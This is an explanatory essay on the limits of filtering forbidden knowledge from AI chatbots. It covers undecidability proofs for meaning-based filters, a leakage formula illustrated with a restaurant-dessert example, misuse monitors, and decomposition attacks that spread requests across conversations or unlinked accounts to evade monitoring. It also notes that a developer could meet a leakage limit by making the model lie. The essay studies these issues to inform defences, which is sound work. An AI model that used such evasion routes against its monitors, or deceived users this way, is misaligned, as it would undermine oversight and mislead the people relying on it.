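*Deep Ignorance* tested recalling and reading. Its results show little about deriving, because the models were small and had not been trained to work through long problems. A much more capable model trained on the same filtered text may therefore be able to derive the removed material, even if a smaller one scores at chance on a quiz.

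Removing the physics from the training data would stop the model from calculating the fact, but it would also make the model useless to engineers, weather forecasters and students. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a better model can infer the same fact from fewer and less direct clues. To keep the fact hidden, a developer would have to remove more harmless text for each new model.

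Some facts are much harder to derive than others. A model couldn't work out from physics who first made tea on the summit, for example. Filtering should stay effective longest for facts like that and for experimental results that theory can't predict. This could still be valuable, because a dangerous project may depend on practical details that people found by trial and error. But Mythos 5's predictions suggest that a later model could supply some of those details too.

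Filtering can still make an answer easier to catch when the model has to work it out. Rathi and Radford point out that an advanced model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give a classifier much more text to examine than a short answer from memory would. Only a company that runs the model on its own computers can rely on this advantage.

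## Mathematical limits on filtering by meaning

Unlike a filter that compares words with a list, a filter for forbidden knowledge has to judge what a text means or what someone could do with it. Researchers have proved that no filter can get every such judgement right. They have also worked out how to measure what a series of permitted answers reveals about a forbidden one.

### A question that no program can always answer

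*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that whether a model's output has a forbidden meaning is, in general, undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case correctly and always finish. Many individual cases may still be easy.

The argument concerns outputs that are computer programs. Suppose the company that forbids its chatbot to reveal a launch date also forbids it to write any program that prints the date. A program might contain the date and never print it, or calculate the date without containing it, so the filter has to determine what the program will print.

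A perfect filter can't exist. If one did, someone could take any program M and write a new program that runs M silently and prints the launch date once M finishes. The new program would break the rule only if M finishes, so the filter's verdict would reveal whether M ever does. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this for every M. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program that predicts whether it will itself finish and then does the opposite.

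Even one short program can be too hard to judge. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but mathematicians haven't proved it, so nobody knows whether the program is safe.

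Glukhov and colleagues rely on a more general result, Rice's theorem, which covers any rule about what programs do, provided some programs comply and others don't. The theorem assumes programs have unlimited time and memory, and that the filter must be right about all of them. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because real computers have limited memory and chatbots write answers of limited length. They give a separate argument for answers of limited length, which relies on the fact that a text can have a meaning its reader can recover but the filter can't.

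### Why filters still work on most ordinary text

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any possible text, a perfect filter exists only for a decidable rule. A list of banned phrases is decidable because a program can search for them. With an undecidable rule, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

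Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare. There are infinitely many multiples of a million, but they make up only one in a million whole numbers. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no minimum error rate for the texts a model is likely to write. They show that for any rule, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks a permitted answer. The filter has a finite list of texts that covers nearly everything the model is likely to write, and it passes only the permitted texts on that list. Nobody could compile that list for a real chatbot, but because it exists, the theorem doesn't rule out a very accurate filter.

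Pérez-Acle reached a similar conclusion from simulations with 2.2 million random programs. Programs designed to defeat the checker caused the difficulty, and typical programs seldom did. A time limit makes every rule decidable, because the checker can run each program until time runs out. But a checker that is always right must use nearly the whole limit on some programs, which may be too slow to be useful.

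Pérez-Acle also proved that any rulebook that admits only safe programs leaves out some safe program about as long as the rulebook. Adding that program makes the rulebook longer, and the longer rulebook leaves out another safe program.

In practice, a filter can be useful and still have gaps. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor that rarely flagged anything in 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Without the monitor, outside testers had found successful attacks for 77 of 88 harmful behaviours. With it on, at least one attack still went unflagged for 16 of them.

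Developers usually want a filter that runs faster than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no such filter can reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about meaning state how many errors are acceptable, in what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. "Never reveal the launch date" might become "reveal it in fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations, and to no more than 1 in 50 professional testers who each try for a week". The rule needs both figures because a filter that rarely fails on ordinary text can still fail often against someone who searches for its mistakes.

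A rule about actions can be easier to enforce than a rule about meaning. A monitor that can check and block every command an AI agent issues can prevent the agent from ever sending an email. This doesn't help when the forbidden act is telling someone something, because the monitor then has to evaluate what the text means.

### Measuring what an answer reveals

Judging each answer correctly on its own doesn't show how much several answers reveal together. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* that an asker can combine permitted answers to recover restricted ones. They therefore judge an answer by how much it changes what the asker can conclude about a forbidden question, given what the asker already knows.

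In words, the leakage is the asker's chance of being right afterwards, multiplied by the logarithm of that chance divided by the chance beforehand. In symbols:

*L* = *p*₁ × log₂(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the probability the asker assigned to the correct forbidden answer before the conversation, and *p*₁ is the probability afterwards. The logarithm counts how many times this probability has doubled, so the result is in bits.

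Multiplying by *p*₁ gives less weight to increases that leave the probability small. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, or about 3.17 doublings. The leakage is 2.85 bits in the first case but 0.03 in the second, where the asker is still almost certain to be wrong.

A system is safe under this definition if its expected leakage stays below a chosen limit, whatever questions someone asks, up to a set number. The limit must hold for every level of prior knowledge the developer chooses to consider. An answer that convinces the asker of something false leaks nothing, so a developer could meet the limit by having the model lie.

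Glukhov and colleagues also proved that limiting leakage limits how useful answers can be. They measure usefulness by the information an honest user gains about their own question. Usefulness can be high only if what the user wants to know doesn't depend on the forbidden knowledge, or if the answer leads a malicious asker towards a permitted conclusion.

### The cost to an honest user

Suppose a restaurant serves one of eight surprise desserts, all equally likely. Each contains a different combination of nuts, milk and egg, from none to all three. The restaurant's chatbot must keep the dessert secret but may answer yes-or-no questions about ingredients. Each answer halves the possibilities, so the secret amounts to 3 bits.

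| Ingredients the chatbot has confirmed or ruled out | Desserts still possible | Chance of a correct guess | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1/8 | 0 bits |
| Nuts | 4 | 1/4 | 0.25 bits |
| Nuts and milk | 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Nuts, milk and egg | 1 | 1 | 3 bits |

The restaurant could limit the chance of a correct guess, which *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) uses to measure how exposed a secret is. If it caps that chance at 1/4, the chatbot must stop after one answer. A guest allergic to both nuts and milk can then find out about the nuts but not the milk, and has to skip dessert despite never wanting to know the secret.

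The guest could try a single question, "Is it free of both nuts and milk?" Two of the eight desserts are. A "no" leaves six possibilities and stays within the cap, but a "yes" leaves only two and exceeds it. If the chatbot refused only when the answer was "yes", the refusal would reveal the answer, so it has to refuse in both cases.

Glukhov and colleagues also studied adding random errors to answers so that they reveal less. To give two answers and stay within the cap, the chatbot would have to make each one wrong at least 29% of the time, which would be dangerous for someone with a nut allergy.

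The chatbot can still say what time dessert is served, because the time is the same for all eight desserts. If the kitchen offered to make any of them without nuts or milk, the chatbot could also promise the guest a safe dessert. This would reveal nothing about which dessert the restaurant had chosen, because the promise would be true for all eight.

A chatbot's answer can reveal far more than one bit. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) uses the amount of information in each response to calculate the minimum number of questions someone needs to ask. At one bit per answer, a guest needs three answers to identify the dessert with certainty. A longer reply such as "It's the only one without nuts, milk or egg" would reveal all three bits.

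### What the asker already knows

How much a yes-or-no answer leaks depends on what the recipient already knows. An answer that halves the possibilities leaks 0.25 bits to a guest who starts with eight possible desserts, 0.5 bits to one who starts with four, and 1 bit to one who starts with two. It leaks nothing to a waiter who already knows the dessert.

A guest who saw a delivery of hazelnuts, for example, may already have narrowed the desserts to the four that contain nuts. One answer about milk then gives this guest a 50% chance of guessing correctly, which exceeds the cap. To allow for such guests, the chatbot would have to refuse even the first question from everyone.

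In the dessert example, the restaurant can list every possible secret and give each one a probability, but a developer can't do that for most dangerous subjects. Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark and compared the probabilities that an AI model gave to the options before and after it received other answers. A developer can't measure a human user's probabilities, and real questions rarely come with four possible answers.

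What people know before they ask also depends on other models. Models from different developers refuse different questions, as the BioTIER results showed, so a guest might learn about the nuts from one chatbot and the milk from another. Each chatbot would have given only one answer, but the guest's chance of guessing correctly would be 1/2. To prevent this, the two companies would have to share records of what their chatbots had told each guest.

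If another chatbot reveals the dessert outright, the restaurant's later answers leak nothing to anyone who already knows. The measure shares this weakness with uplift.

### Memory across conversations

A chatbot that can't remember earlier conversations can only limit how much each answer leaks on its own. If it allows any answer that would leak at most 0.25 bits to someone who has seen no earlier answers, it can still leak all 3 bits by answering questions about nuts, milk and egg in three conversations.

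Glukhov and colleagues proved that the total information an asker can gain is at most the number of answers multiplied by the limit for each one, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. But the limit for each answer has to hold for the best-informed asker. In the dessert example, someone who has narrowed the choice to two gains 1 bit from the next answer, so the developer must count 1 bit for each answer rather than 0.25.

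A system with memory can keep a running total of what it has leaked, much as the compilation clause lets officials judge a collection as a whole. *MNC* (2026) tested a total leakage budget for AI agents that send each other messages based on private data. Raising the budget to 1.0 increased the share of tasks the agents completed from 42.1% to 56.7%, but it also increased leakage to the most successful attacker from 1.2% to 4.8%. Doubling the budget to 2.0 increased that leakage to 6.2% without helping the agents complete more tasks, so a developer can choose a budget larger than honest users need.

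*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching earlier conversations for related requests, but warns that the service would have to retain sensitive histories. That raises questions about consent, access and how long to keep the histories.

Business customers have objected to such retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that companies found it hard to use Anthropic's most capable models with confidential information because Anthropic kept their data. Anthropic is now introducing a system that lets organisations keep the monitoring records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI has announced a system that monitors for misuse without retaining customers' conversations.

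### Separate accounts

A filter that remembers earlier questions also has to group them by the right people. Suppose three accounts each ask the restaurant's chatbot about a different ingredient. The accounts could belong to three guests with different allergies who never meet, or to one person trying to find out what the dessert is. The chatbot receives the same questions in both cases.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that no analysis of the requests alone can tell such cases apart if the service cannot link the accounts. They tested ten defences, allowing each to block at most 1% of the harmless requests that resembled parts of an attack and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. The researchers suggest that services need other evidence or controls, such as reliable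 identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had more success with a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts. In simulated traffic, it caught coordinated cyber misuse about 30% earlier than standard monitors, with almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' result, because the monitor relies on similarities between the parts of an attack, and Sun and colleagues studied parts that look just like ordinary requests.

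Harmless groups can also behave like coordinated ones. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies people who use many accounts to copy a model by questioning it. Suppose a class of students sends the same pattern of questions as a malicious group in 10% of weeks, and the service accepts a false alarm in at most 1% of weeks. The service can then detect the malicious group at most 10% of the time (1% divided by 10%).

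The same paper shows that the extra activity a group can hide grows only with the square root of total traffic. When traffic quadruples, the group can hide twice as much. Monitoring therefore works better against a project that needs thousands of answers than against an attempt to learn a secret that three answers would reveal.

### Advice that helps only one side

Developers might avoid these problems if they could find answers that help honest users but are useless to attackers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with mathematical games between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an AI system gives advice without knowing who will read it.

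Advice that always lets the defender work out the best defence provably also lets the attacker work out the best attack. In these games, finding the best attack is comparatively easy for someone who already knows the best defence. The proof assumes that the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender. It covers only advice good enough for a perfect defence, so it doesn't show how much an AI system could help with slightly less complete advice.

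Revealing only some facts can work better than revealing all or none of them. In one of the paper's examples, there are four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation lets the defender win in two of them and the attacker win in the other two. If the AI system always reveals the situation, or never does, each side wins half the time on average. If it reveals only the two that favour the defender, the defender wins three quarters of the time on average, because both sides still have to guess in the other two. This requires predicting which side each fact would help, but a fact about a software flaw may help whichever side acts on it first.
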